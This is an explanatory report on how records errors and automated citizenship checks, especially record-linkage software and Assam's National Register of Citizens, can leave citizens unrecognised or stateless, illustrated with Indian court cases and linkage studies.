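# Automated citizenship checks and the risk of statelessness

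## What makes someone a citizen, and how can a records error leave them stateless?

Citizenship, which international lawyers more often call nationality, is the legal bond between a person and a state. Governments record it in birth registers, voter rolls and passport files, and a growing number use software to compare those records. When the records disagree, officials sometimes treat a citizen as a foreigner. If no other country recognizes that person as a citizen either, they are stateless.

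Md. Rahim Ali, a labourer from Assam in north-east India, lost recognition of his citizenship because his papers did not match, although no software was involved. The Supreme Court of India set out the history in *Md. Rahim Ali v. State of Assam* (2024). His documents showed his parents on their village's voter lists in 1965 and 1970, and Ali himself on the 1985 list. In May 2004 a police officer came to his house on a superior's order and gave him seven days to prove his Indian nationality. He produced nothing in time. The police then alleged that he had come from a named village in Bangladesh after 25 March 1971, the cut-off date in Assam's special citizenship rules. In 2012 a Foreigners Tribunal, one of the bodies that decide such cases, declared him a foreigner in his absence. He blamed illness, but the High Court disbelieved him and dismissed his petition in 2015.

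In 2017 the Supreme Court told the tribunal to examine Ali's papers. The tribunal again found him to be a foreigner, only because the English spellings of names and some dates varied between documents. The Supreme Court called these differences minor. The judges observed that officials spell names as they hear them, and that one name can take different forms in Assamese, Bangla, Hindi and English. They counted the discrepancies in Ali's favour, reasoning that an illegal migrant would have taken more care over his papers. In July 2024 they declared him an Indian citizen. He had died on 28 December 2021, according to Oneindia's *Branded 'Foreigner' 12 Years Ago, SC Declares Assam Resident A 'Citizen' Posthumously*.

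### Citizenship in law and proof of citizenship

Most people become citizens at birth. Some countries give citizenship to children born on their territory (*jus soli*), others to the children of their citizens (*jus sanguinis*), and many mix the two. A smaller number of people naturalise, meaning that they apply for citizenship later in life and the state grants it.

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, also has a mandate to protect stateless people. Its *Handbook on Protection of Stateless Persons* (2014) divides routes to citizenship by whether the state has to act. Naturalisation requires an official decision, which produces a certificate, so an official who finds no certificate may assume that citizenship was never granted. Citizenship by birth or descent usually requires no decision. The child becomes a national as soon as the legal conditions are met, and typically nobody issues a document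 to record it. A birth certificate records where the child was born and to whom, which is evidence of the facts that made the child a citizen, but in most countries citizenship does not depend on the certificate.

Most citizens rarely have to prove their citizenship. Officials assume it until someone wants a passport or a public-sector job, and even then they usually accept whatever document an earlier official accepted. This works badly for people who have little contact with government offices. In Ali's case, the Supreme Court of India noted that villagers who own no property may have no government documents, because nobody ever required them to have any.

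A person can be a citizen in law and have no way of proving it. In 2025, for example, the Indian government sent Sunali Khatun, from West Bengal, to Bangladesh as a suspected foreigner. According to Firstpost, a Supreme Court judge remarked that if she could establish that Bodu Sheikh was her father, and nobody questioned his citizenship, then she and her son were Indian. Her case depended on evidence of her birth, and because citizenship by descent passes from parent to child, a gap in her papers also affects her son's claim.

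### Who counts as stateless

Article 1 of the 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as someone "not considered as a national by any State" when that state applies its own law. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, regards this definition as customary law, so it matters even in countries that never joined the treaty. Under UNHCR's handbook, an examiner needs to consider only states with which the person has a relevant link, such as birth, descent, marriage or long residence. For a man from Assam whom police accuse of being Bangladeshi, those states are India and Bangladesh.

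Under UNHCR's reading of "considered", someone whom the authorities treat as a foreigner is not a national, even if he meets every condition in the statute. UNHCR has in mind countries where officials discriminate against a group or routinely demand proof that the statute does not require. Where officials generally obey the courts, however, a binding judgment in the person's favour counts as the state's position, and an official who still refuses to recognise him is violating a citizen's rights. The examiner must assess the person's status on the day of the decision, without guessing how an appeal will end.

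After the High Court dismissed Ali's petition in November 2015, India's authorities considered him a foreigner, and the police never produced any evidence tying him to Bangladesh. He was therefore arguably stateless for the last six years of his life, although the Supreme Court later found that he was a citizen. The judges did not call Ali stateless, but they wrote that a person whom India declares a foreigner becomes stateless if the other country refuses him, and may then spend the rest of his life in confinement.

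Many people fit the 1954 definition awkwardly, and lawyers have long disagreed about what to call them. The older label, "de facto stateless", describes someone who has a nationality but gets no benefit from it. No treaty defines the term. The conference that adopted the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness recommended that states treat such people as stateless in law where possible, but UNHCR noted in a paper on the term that the treaty's binding duties do not extend to them. Experts whom UNHCR convened in 2010 could not agree on the label's scope. Some thought that a nationality could be ineffective even inside a person's own country. A broader group limited the term to people outside their own country who cannot get its protection or have good reason not to want it. Under that narrower definition, Ali could never have been de facto stateless because he had lived in India all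 his life.

UNHCR warns in its handbook that officials may describe people as de facto stateless when they actually meet the 1954 treaty's definition of a stateless person, and so withhold the protection the treaty guarantees. It stopped reporting de facto stateless populations in mid-2019 for much the same reason.

"Administrative statelessness" is a newer descriptive phrase, not found in any treaty, for the condition of a person who is entitled to a nationality but whom officials will not recognise or document. The phrase makes the cause clear, but it covers two different legal positions. Someone whom officials refuse to recognise as a matter of settled practice may well meet the 1954 definition of a stateless person. A person waiting for a registrar to correct a mistake is still a national, though their own state is failing them.

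A citizen whom the records wrongly exclude seems to face much the same hardship as a stateless person, and this is an argument for calling both stateless. Hari and Nagpal (2022), in *The National Register of Citizens (NRC) in India*, use "statelessness in situ" for people who become stateless without leaving home. But a citizen who accepts the word "stateless" may be conceding that he has no nationality, which is the point he needs to contest. UNHCR also cautions examiners against finding people stateless when they have a nationality.

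The dispute also affects the count of stateless people. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) reports 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025, 3 per cent more than a year earlier. The total includes people of "undetermined nationality", who lack proof of any nationality and either have links to several states or live in a country that treats them as having a possible claim elsewhere. It therefore includes some people who lack proof because of missing or faulty records, but nobody knows how many. The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, make up 1.8 million of the total.

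The data come from 100 countries. According to the Global Alliance to End Statelessness's *Global Overview*, about half of all countries report nothing, and some of the others count only part of the stateless population they know about. UNHCR's *Update on statelessness, including the Global Alliance* (2026) estimates that millions of people are missing from the data. The statelessness chapter of *Global Trends* mentions India only as the host of 22,700 Rohingya. A government that insists it has only identified foreigners has little reason to report them as stateless, so the count is probably least reliable where citizenship is most disputed.

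### Registering, screening and deciding

Finding that someone is a foreigner involves three separate steps. Officials record births or voters in a register, they screen people against it and flag those who may not be citizens, and a body with legal authority decides each person's status. These steps require different degrees of care. The register has to be usable and a flag needs only a reason to look further, but the final decision has to be right about the person. Mistakes do most of their damage when one office relies on another's result without considering how rough it was.

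Ali's case followed this pattern. The enumerators recorded names and dates casually, and the Supreme Court of India pointed out that an electoral roll is not legal proof of a date of birth. The police officer's screening consisted of asking for papers and noting that none came. Indian law puts the burden of proof on the suspect, so the tribunal found Ali to be foreign because the papers were missing. When papers did arrive, it disbelieved them because of the enumerators' spellings. None of these steps produced new information about where Ali was born. A tribunal had already found that his sibling was not a foreigner.

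When Assam compiled its National Register of Citizens, officials left Ali off because the tribunal had already ruled against him, and an earlier Supreme Court judgment made that ruling binding on them. To anyone who looked him up afterwards, his absence would have seemed to confirm the ruling, although the ruling had caused it.

This also happens outside India. *'Untrustworthy and Unbelievable'*, Sabhapandit and Baruah's study of women who have to prove their citizenship in Assam, cites research from the Dominican Republic in which officials' own spelling errors could be enough to prompt an investigation.

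### Degrees of automation

Software can be used at any of these points, and its role can be small or large. For example, it might compare an old voter roll that spells a man's father's name "Solimuddin" with the man's own certificate, which spells it "Salimuddin."

In a *digitised search*, a clerk types a name, the computer lists matching entries, and the clerk judges whether any of them belongs to the right person. A clerk who types the wrong vowel may find nothing, but can try again.

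*Fixed rules* take that judgement away from the clerk. Someone writes a condition in advance, such as flagging every applicant whose father's name differs from the one on the roll, and the program applies it to everyone. It flags Solimuddin's son, but he or his lawyer can read the rule and see why.

*Statistical matching* scores how likely two records are to belong to the same person, instead of giving a yes or no answer. A changed vowel lowers the score a little, and a different village lowers it more. Someone has to choose the score at which the program joins the records. A higher threshold wrongly joins fewer records of different people but misses more true matches.

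In *machine-learned classification*, developers feed a program past cases with their outcomes, and the program derives its own pattern for telling citizens from foreigners. If the outcomes came from tribunals that disbelieved people over spelling differences, the program will reproduce those judgments, and it may be hard to tell which detail decided a given case.

The most recent step is AI that reads documents or drafts decisions. A model transcribes the scanned certificate, summarises the file and proposes a ruling for an official to sign. The official may never see the original page, and if the model misreads a letter when transcribing it, the draft can state the error as fact.

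Where software played a part in the exclusions in Assam, the Dominican Republic and Britain, it was mostly digitised search and fixed rules. People wrote the rules and made the decisive choices. More automation does not have to mean more exclusion. Ali would have fared better with a program that rated Solimuddin and Salimuddin as probably the same man than he did before his tribunal. In its 2026 update, UNHCR similarly says that national digital identity systems could help resolve statelessness, but may worsen exclusion if their designers do not allow for people whose papers are missing.

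### What follows when recognition goes

An office can refuse someone over their nationality when they apply for a passport, register to vote, seek public employment or claim government services. A person can lose some of these rights and keep others. Under Assam's special rules, people who arrived from what is now Bangladesh between the start of 1966 and 25 March 1971, and whom a tribunal has found to be foreigners, must register with the authorities. They lose the vote for ten years but keep a citizen's other rights, including the right to a passport. If a tribunal decides that someone arrived after the cut-off, as it did with Ali, this arrangement does not apply and they can be detained and deported.

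People left stateless can also lose work and benefits. UNHCR lists employment, education, healthcare and freedom of movement among the things stateless people struggle to obtain. Verma, a law student at the University of Delhi who has assisted on such cases, describes families in India who lose welfare and pass the exclusion on to their children. She also recalls Mohd. Sanaullah, a retired army officer whom the system declared a foreigner and later exonerated. His case suggests that ordinary records may not be enough to settle someone's citizenship, since a career in the army did not settle his.

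A person can be detained before a tribunal decides whether they are a citizen. Under the order that governed Assam's tribunals at the time of the Ali judgment, anyone who could produce no proof of citizenship and could not arrange bail had to be held in a detention centre while the case went on.

Expelling someone requires another state to take them. In May 2026 Bangladesh's foreign ministry wrote to India that it would accept only people who were confirmed as Bangladeshi citizens and came through proper channels. Krishnan (2026), in *India*, a report for the broadcaster DW, cites this letter along with figures from West Bengal's chief minister, who said that about 4,800 people had already been sent across the border and another 836 were in custody. If the state government was right about everyone it expelled, they are Bangladeshis who returned home by an irregular route. Anyone it misidentified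 was expelled from the country that should regard them as a national and is now in one that does not.

Indian authorities detained Khatun in Delhi in June 2025 and sent her and five others to Bangladesh within three days without verifying their citizenship, according to The Wire's *Bring Them Back First*. In September 2025, the Calcutta High Court found this haste constitutionally indefensible and ordered the government to bring the group back (Mehrotra and Upadhyay, 2026, *How Deportation Orders Test Rule Of Law And India's Global Obligations*). The government challenged the order, but in December it agreed to return Khatun, who was pregnant, and her son on humanitarian grounds. *As Centre Brings Back Persons Sent To Bangladesh* (Jain, 2026) attributes the expulsions to suspicion about their citizenship and mentions no software. By August 2026 the whole group was back in India "as a special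 case", with their citizenship still to be verified, and the Supreme Court closed the proceedings without deciding the question of law.

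## How does software match a person to a citizenship record, and how does it fail?

Software that helps officials check citizenship first has to find the person in the records. This step, called record linkage, involves deciding whether two records, such as a birth certificate and a 1970 voter roll, refer to the same person or family. The program can miss a match by failing to join two records of one person, or make a false match by joining the records of two different people. If an office treats a missing record as grounds for suspicion, a missed match casts doubt on a citizen.

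The software works in stages, from the scanned page to a final score. Later stages use the text that earlier ones produced, so a misread letter usually goes uncorrected.

### Turning paper into text

Many records that matter for citizenship are old, handwritten and on paper. *Large Scale Genealogical Information Extraction From Handwritten Quebec Parish Records* (Tarride, Maarand and colleagues, 2023) describes software that processed two million scanned pages to add births and deaths from 1850 to 1916 to BALSAC, a database of Quebec families. The software located the lines of writing, transcribed them, picked out names, dates and places, and separated one entry from the next. On test pages it made 6.4 errors per hundred characters and got about one word in six wrong.

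A second program cleaned the results by comparing each name with a list of 1.8 million that the project had built up over fifty years. When a name looked wrong, the program replaced it with the listed name that looked most similar in handwriting. This corrects many misreadings, but it could also replace a rare surname missing from the list with a different one. Dates written out in French words also had to be converted, because 1899 is literally 10-8-100-4-20-10-9.

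In a first batch of Catholic registers, 74 per cent of nearly 2.5 million birth and death entries passed the team's checks. Most of the rest failed because the software had run two entries together or left a required name blank. The team also set aside 31,863 entries as special cases. Registers at the time customarily gave only an Indigenous person's first name, with a word marking them as Indigenous. Entries for foundlings and children born outside marriage lacked the name of one or both parents. Other entries recorded people who had died on immigrant boats, whose families were probably not in the database. BALSAC joins records mainly through the names of a couple, so it had too little information to link these entries.

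A research database can reasonably postpone the hard cases, but a citizenship check that did the same would leave a foundling without a record, however well the software read the handwriting. Tarride and colleagues say that the rejected entries are spread randomly across years and regions, though the special cases are plainly not spread randomly across people.

Recognition software has improved since then. The newest systems are vision-language models, which generate text from an image and use their language training to fill in what the image leaves unclear. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested several of them on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten, from Uruguay's military dictatorship. On the median page, the best model got 1.7 per cent of characters wrong, against 11.9 per cent for Tesseract, a long-established program. The same model's mean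 error was 11.2 per cent, because it occasionally failed badly.

Vision-language models also make a different kind of error. An older program that misreads a letter often leaves a visibly broken word, whereas a vision-language model may supply a plausible word that is not on the page. The researchers told the models, where they could, to preserve spelling and invent nothing, but some still corrected spelling, and did so inconsistently, with one model fixing one misspelling and leaving another. Gardella and colleagues consider names and dates especially prone to such errors because the surrounding text gives few clues to the correct reading. In a citizenship file, a model that silently corrects a father's name on the certificate but not on the voter roll creates a mismatch that is not in the original documents.

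Language and script also matter. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) compared ten systems on Hindi text, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the ten did far worse on 300 scans of real printed pages than on clean computer-made images. Handwriting also causes errors. *CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical documents in many languages, found that models often confuse letters that look alike, and that this often happens in proper names.

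A language model can also correct the text afterwards. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), the best combination of program and model cut the character error rate in old newspapers to 1.5 per cent. But a smaller model raised one program's rate from 3.7 to 4.8 per cent, because small models tended to add text of their own.

### Choosing and comparing records

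Once the records are text, the program has to decide which ones to compare. In *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, Kabudula, Clark and colleagues (2014) tried to link 93,507 villagers in rural South Africa with 10,790 clinic records, which gave over a billion possible pairs. They used blocking, in which the program compares only pairs that already have something in common. Each pair had to match on sex and birth year, on sex and village, or on the initials of both names with ages no more than ten years apart.

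If a woman's two records differ in birth year, village and surname, the software never compares them, even if a neighbour would recognise her at once. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* that such missed matches are hard to measure in large files because so many pairs are excluded from comparison.

For the pairs that remain, the program scores how similar the names are. A common measure, Jaro-Winkler, runs from 0 to 1. It counts the letters two names share in roughly the same places and adds a bonus if they begin alike. "Solimuddin" and "Salimuddin" score 0.94. But Assamese has letters pronounced *s* that clerks may write in English as *ch*, and "Solimuddin" and "Chalimuddin" score only 0.84.

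Kabudula and colleagues got some of their best results when they counted two names as agreeing at a similarity score of 0.9 or above, and markedly worse results at 0.7. Rentsch, Kabudula and colleagues (2018), in *Point-of-contact Interactive Record Linkage (PIRL)*, used 0.8 for a similar project in Tanzania. The names Chalimuddin and Solimuddin would count as agreeing at the Tanzanian cut-off but not at 0.9.

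### Scoring a pair

Most linkage programs combine these comparisons with a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Each field, such as birth year, has two probabilities:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person. It falls when clerks record the field carelessly.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. It rises when many people share the same value.

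If the field agrees, the pair gets log₂(*m*/*u*) points. If it disagrees, the pair gets log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)) points, normally a negative number. The program adds up the points, and each additional point doubles the odds that both records belong to the same person.

Suppose a man's certificate gives his name, his father's name, his birth year and his village, and the program compares it with an entry on an old roll. The values below are invented. Real values vary. *Estimating parameters for probabilistic linkage of privacy-preserved datasets* reports *m* values of 0.87 to 0.98 for first names in files from three Australian states, and a *u* of about 0.01 for birth year.

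| Field | *m* | *u* | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Father's name | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Birth year | 0.8 | 0.02 | +5.3 | −2.3 |
| Village | 0.9 | 0.005 | +7.5 | −3.3 |

If all four fields agree, the pair scores 25.8. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the roll. If the roll lists 100,000 people and the man appears once, a randomly chosen entry has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being his. A match is then about 5 per cent likely at 12.4 points, as likely as not at 16.6 and 95 per cent likely at 20.9. A designer might therefore link every pair above 20.9, reject every pair below 12.4 and send the rest to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that two thresholds of this kind leave the fewest undecided pairs for any chosen error rates, as *(Almost) all of entity resolution* explains.

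If the roll spells the father's name Solimuddin and the certificate spells it Salimuddin, the names still count as agreeing at a cut-off of 0.9, so the score stays at 25.8 and the program links the records. If the certificate says Chalimuddin instead, the father's name subtracts 3.3 points rather than adding 6.5. The total drops to 16.0, the probability of a match falls to about 40 per cent, and the program no longer links the records automatically. If someone also guessed the man's birth year wrongly, the score is 8.4 and the program rejects the pair without anyone looking at it.

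The man's brother has a different name but the same father and village. Suppose the clerk who wrote the roll gave both brothers the same estimated birth year, but spelled the father's name Chalimuddin in the brother's entry. That entry also scores 16.0 against the man's certificate, because only the man's own name differs. The scores are therefore the same for the right man, whose father's name is misspelled, and for his brother. Part of the problem is that the method normally treats the fields as independent, although within a family they are not. Dasylva and colleagues warn that this assumption often biases a program's estimates of its own error rates.

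### Human review of the doubtful pairs

A clerk reviewing the 16.0 pair can improve on the score only by using information the score leaves out. In the South African study, two reviewers spent about five hours each on 1,131 borderline pairs. The share of true matches found rose from 83.6 to 84.3 per cent, and the share of links that were correct rose from 95.1 to 96.9 per cent.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), two people judged each of 62,000 pairs of health records from Indiana and disagreed on 3.9 per cent of them. The sample was random and included many easy pairs, so the disagreement rate for borderline pairs is probably higher.

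Matching works much better when someone asks the person. In the Tanzanian project, a fieldworker sat with each clinic patient, entered their details and went through the twenty best candidate records with them. In an example from Rentsch and colleagues, a woman's older record does not appear in the first search. Asked why her details might have differed, she says she has since married, and a second search under her maiden name finds the record. The interviews took a median of six minutes. The researchers estimate that full automation would have found only about half the true matches.

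### Whose records fail to match

Linkage errors tend to affect the same groups of people. The South African study used fingerprints to establish which records belonged to the same person. Among 623 people with a confirmed match, the best automated method linked 94.6 per cent of the men but 87.1 per cent of the women. It linked 92.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 and 70.7 per cent of those over 64.

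Women may have appeared under a married name in one file and a maiden name in the other, and older people may not have known their exact birth date. Comparing spelling cannot match a maiden name to an unrelated married name. In another study, *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors*, 64.7 per cent of the people whom the program failed to link correctly had completely different surnames in their two records.

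The method also linked 90.1 per cent of South Africans but 79.2 per cent of other residents, many of whom had come from Mozambique as refugees. Human review widened the gap slightly. The second group had only 96 people, and Kabudula and colleagues could not establish the cause of the gap. Still, an official would be most likely to question the nationality of people in this group.

Christen and Schnell (2021), in *Big Data is not the New Oil*, also list several naming customs that disrupt record linkage, including names that do not fit a first-middle-last pattern and names that can be spelled more than one way in the Roman alphabet. In *How ethnic name variations influence data linkage results*, a preliminary study of American voter files, Lam, Ziyad and colleagues (2024) caution that the same similarity formula can produce different spreads of scores for different ethnic groups, so one cut-off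 may not suit them all.

People with common names face another difficulty. Careful programs give more points for agreement on a rare name because it is stronger evidence of a match. If one man in twenty on the roll shared our man's name, agreeing on it would earn 4.2 points instead of 6.5, and the misspelling of his father's name would leave him with 13.7, barely above the score for automatic rejection. A program that ignored how common the name was would give him the full 6.5, but it would also match more strangers to each other. Christen and Schnell add that the problem grows with the database, because a larger file contains more people with similar records.

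Some recorded birth dates are guesses. When a form requires a birth date and nobody knows it, staff often enter 1 January. Two offices may guess different years for the same person, and a program then counts the difference as evidence of two people. India's election software has flagged voters because of discrepancies between records.

In Indiana data, Barboi and colleagues found that matching accuracy varied most among pairs of records with missing or conflicting details, and that it differed between databases as well as between groups of people. Better record-keeping would therefore remove some of the unfairness, but it cannot repair a register that closed decades ago.

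### A whole country at once

Germany's Federal Statistical Office plans to base the 2031 census on registers alone, linking records on a national scale. To find people who are on a town's resident list but no longer live there, it will look for "signs of life" in ten other registers, from driving licences to farmers' social insurance. If a person has left no recent trace in them, their entry on the resident list may be wrong. A citizenship check uses the same logic when it counts a missing record against someone.

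Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, simulated the process with 80.2 million synthetic people, built mainly from 2011 census data. They gave them realistic households, names and birthplaces, then added typing errors, old addresses and outdated surnames to the registers. They linked the registers with Splink, the program the Federal Statistical Office uses. They varied seven factors, such as the error rate and the share of records carrying a common identification number, to produce 1,458 scenarios.

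When no records had a common number, the program found an average of 99.3 per cent of true matches at the lowest error rate, provided it could use every available detail. With only names, birth date and sex, it found 96.2 per cent, and that fell to 90.8 per cent when errors were four times as frequent. Because the registers are so large, some plausible scenarios produced between 500,000 and a million missed matches for each register, and one of the worst produced 4.9 million. A common number on 90 per cent of records helped greatly, but the number of missed matches still ranged from about 53,000 to 732,000.

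False matches were rare throughout, at no more than about 0.07 per cent of links in the averages without common numbers. This is partly because linkage in German official statistics is customarily tuned to avoid false matches, even though it then misses more true ones. That is sensible for a census, where a wrong link corrupts the data and a missing one prompts an enquiry. In a citizenship check, the same setting would mean that most errors affect citizens whose records the program fails to find. A claim through a parent or grandparent also needs several links to succeed, each of which can fail.

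Schnell and Weiand calculate that resolving 450,000 doubtful cases in a single register, at fifteen minutes each, would occupy about 66 people for a year.

The error rates are the weakest part of the simulation. Almost nobody has published figures on the quality of names and dates in German registers, so the researchers took theirs from a study of Hamburg pupils and multiplied them by 4, 8 or 16 to allow for ageing data. The simulation was otherwise optimistic, because it treated names as already cleaned and assumed that common numbers were always right. Two real exercises suggest that its results are plausible. When officials first added tax numbers to the national weapons register, they could assign one to only about 90 per cent of people. While Germany was introducing those numbers between 2007 and 2014, on average 23.5 per cent of the entries could not be assigned uniquely from the available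 data.

### What language models can and cannot fix

The similarity scores that failed in the case of Chalimuddin's son compare only the letters in names. Dasanaike (2026) points out in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* that such scores rate "Robert" and "Roberta" as nearly identical and "Robert" and "Bob" as quite different. The scores cannot compare a name in Assamese script with one in English unless someone transliterates it first. Language models, by contrast, have learned from text in which the same people and places appear under many spellings and scripts.

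Dasanaike's program, EnsembleLink, matches records in two steps. It first converts every record into a list of numbers, with similar lists for records with similar meanings, and retrieves the thirty closest candidates for each person. It adds another thirty that share short runs of letters. Language models and letter-based measures then score each candidate, and the program gives less weight to a scorer that rarely agrees with the others. EnsembleLink needs no hand-labeled examples and can search a million records for a thousand people in about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

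On clean administrative records it did as well as Splink and a similar program, fastLink. Its advantage was on messier material, where it linked names in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English forms more accurately than fuzzylink, a tool that relies on one of OpenAI's models. This could help someone like Rahim Ali, whose papers gave names in varying English spellings. But the test names had established English forms to match, and the name of a farmer's father usually doesn't.

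Such programs also make a decision harder to contest. With the Fellegi-Sunter method, a lawyer can show that writing Solimuddin as Chalimuddin lowered the client's score by 9.8 points. EnsembleLink joins all the fields of a record into one string before comparing it, so its single score doesn't show how much the spelling of the name mattered.

Software cannot match people who have no record, such as a child whose parents never registered the birth or a family whose village register burned. Christen and Schnell note that even databases meant to cover everyone tend to leave out children, people without a fixed address and people who avoid government services.

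In these cases a more capable matcher may do harm in a different way. By default, EnsembleLink returns the best candidate for every search, even when the right record doesn't exist. That candidate may be a cousin, or a namesake with a foreign birthplace. Kabudula and colleagues found that their older software also picked someone of similar age and sex when it could not find the right person. Dasanaike offers a minimum score as a safeguard, and tests EnsembleLink with the true match removed for one voter in five.

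Better matching will clear many citizens whose status is now in doubt because of a misspelling. A larger share of the people still unmatched will then be those whose records were lost or never existed, and officials who have come to trust the software may be less inclined to believe them.

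## How did Assam's citizens' register leave out 1.9 million people?

Between 2015 and 2019, officials in Assam asked every household to prove from old records that its members were Indian citizens. About 33 million people applied for a place on the National Register of Citizens, and the final list left out 1.9 million of them. Software searched the records and compared families, but officers made the decisions. Being left off the list did not by itself take away anyone's citizenship, but seven years later the people left out still have not received the papers they need to appeal.

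### Why Assam wanted a register

Officials compiled the original register from the 1951 census. It listed the houses in each village in order and the people living in them, and the government hoped it would help to identify illegal migrants from across the new border with East Pakistan. Migration remained divisive in Assam, and from 1979 the All Assam Students' Union led a campaign to make the government find and remove foreigners. The campaign ended in 1985 with the Assam Accord, which set the cut-off date for arrival at midnight on 24 March 1971, just before Bangladesh declared independence.

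Ahmed, a geographer at Sikkim University, explained in a 2018 essay that the campaign's leaders saw migration as a threat to Assamese identity. An updated register would separate migrants from citizens. Muslims of Bengali origin, whom neighbours and police often suspect of being Bangladeshi, also stood to gain, because a place on an official list might end the suspicion. Groups representing them are now among those asking the courts to put the list into force.

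The state government agreed in 2005 to update the register. A local organisation, Assam Public Works, petitioned the Supreme Court in 2009, and a trial run in Barpeta district collapsed the following year. In December 2014 the court gave officials 14 months to finish the update, for which the central government had allowed three years. It then extended the deadline seven times, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2022).

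### How officials checked an application

Prateek Hajela, the civil servant who ran the project, described the procedure in *National Register Of Citizens In Assam*, an October 2016 article in Informatics, while the checks were still under way.

Applicants began by looking for an ancestor in the *legacy data*, meaning the 1951 register and Assam's voter rolls up to the cut-off date. Staff had scanned 626,000 pages, many of them barely legible, and typed out 20.1 million records. Each record had its own number, the Legacy Data Code, and a link to an image of the page. In six months, 2,500 local centres issued 7.7 million codes and a website issued another 6.8 million. Applicants could also use other papers from before the cut-off, such as land records or refugee certificates, but about 95 per cent relied on the legacy data.

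This was a very simple digital search. The project's officials found an early version so inefficient that they told the contractor to use a new algorithm. Anyone who still could not find a grandfather's name, because a clerk had misspelled it in 1966 or an operator had misread the page in 2014, did not get a code.

A code showed only that a man called, say, Solimuddin had voted in a certain village. The applicant also needed a *link document*, such as a birth or school certificate, that named Solimuddin as a parent. If Solimuddin was a grandparent, the applicant needed a link document for each generation.

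By the end of August 2015, households had submitted 6.8 million forms and 66 million documents. A program called DOCSMEN divided up the scanned files so that staff could send each document to the office that had issued it. Hajela counted 3,344 categories of issuing office, plus more than 71,000 schools. Officials there compared each copy with their own records, so a genuine certificate could fail if the office had lost its ledger. Other teams visited applicants at home and recorded what they found as yes or no.

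The next check was family-tree matching, which Hajela called the backbone of the process. He worried about impostors who "adopted" a stranger from the old rolls and then obtained papers to support the claim. Every old record had a unique code, so the software could list everyone who claimed descent from the same person. Each family also had to write out its own tree of the ancestor's descendants by hand, and staff compared it with the computer's list.

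Suppose Solimuddin had two sons and a daughter, and a stranger also used his code. The computer lists four claimants. The sons draw up the family tree and leave out their sister, who married into a distant village thirty years ago. She and the stranger look the same on paper, because both claim descent from Solimuddin and neither is in the family tree. An officer has to tell them apart at a hearing. Some families travelled hundreds of kilometres to these hearings, with as little as a day's notice.

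Software finally gathered each person's results into a Combined Verification Report, which covered the documents, the home visit, the family tree and whether the applicant matched the photograph on the form. A local officer recommended a decision and a district officer made it. No program calculated how likely someone was to be a citizen at any of these steps. The family-tree comparison was closer to a fixed rule that flagged mismatches for people to resolve.

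Applicants had to pass every check, and each check depended on records they had not written, so even small error rates could exclude many citizens. If four checks each wrongly failed 2 per cent of genuine citizens, independently of one another, nearly 8 per cent would fail at least one. Among 33 million people, that is about 2.6 million. The real checks were not independent, since a family with poor papers tended to fail several, and hearings corrected some mistakes.

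### From 33 million applicants to 1.9 million exclusions

Officials published the results in stages.

| Date | Stage | Names on the list | Applicants not on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2017 | First part of the draft | About 19 million | About 14 million, most still under examination |
| 30 July 2018 | Complete draft | 28,983,677 | About 4 million |
| 31 August 2019 | Final list | 31,121,004 | 1,906,657 |

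The final list left out 5.8 per cent of the 33,027,661 applicants. ThePrint's *Assam NRC* (2026) reports that the final totals come from the register's office. The figure for the complete draft comes from a government answer to the Lok Sabha (2018), the lower house of parliament.

After the draft, people could claim a place on the register, and anyone could object to someone else's inclusion. The list grew by about 2.1 million names in the following year, even though officials published an additional list of exclusions, as Firstpost noted. More than half of the people left out of the draft therefore belonged on the register by the project's own standards. Some had since found better documents, and others had persuaded an officer at a second hearing.

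The 1.9 million includes people who filed no claim after the draft. Some may have known they would not qualify. Others may have given up or been unable to afford more journeys and papers.

### Who failed, and why

Married women had particular trouble with link documents. Many rural women marry young and leave school before the examination whose certificate the register accepted, and nobody registered their births. A woman's earliest government document is often a voter card that gives her husband's name and address. To claim citizenship by descent, she had to prove who her father was, which her husband's papers could not do. Ahmed describes Saibun Nesa Laksar, a domestic helper from southern Assam, who took her own life during the application phase because she feared deportation. A neighbour said Laksar had found her husband's legacy data but not her father's.

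Officials had tried to allow for this by letting a married woman submit a certificate from the secretary of her village council, stating whose daughter she was and where she had moved on marriage. Millions of applicants relied on these certificates. In February 2017 the Gauhati High Court, the highest court in Assam, ruled them invalid. The Supreme Court restored them that December, less than four weeks before the first part of the draft came out, but required officials to verify that the council had issued each certificate and that its contents were true. The certificate could prove only the family link, and the woman still had to trace her father to the old records.

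Children also needed documents that linked them to someone else. A father could qualify with an old school certificate while his daughter failed because the family had registered her birth late or not at all. In January 2020 the government's lawyer assured the Supreme Court that the authorities would not send children to detention centres if their parents were on the register.

Relatives who shared an ancestor could also get different results. One brother's certificate might spell their father's name as the 1966 roll did, while another's spelled it differently. Bhattacharyya (2019), in *Making sense of Assam's NRC*, lists some reasons the old records were hard to use. People appeared in different places under different spellings, nobody had given them identification numbers, and the rolls named over 44,000 villages without any consistent code. A circle officer told him that the job needed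 four years rather than one, and that many of the officer's colleagues did not understand their instructions.

Election officers in Assam had long marked some people on the rolls as "doubtful voters". The register excluded anyone with this mark, or with a case pending before a tribunal, until a tribunal cleared them. It often excluded their descendants too, even those whose own papers were in order.

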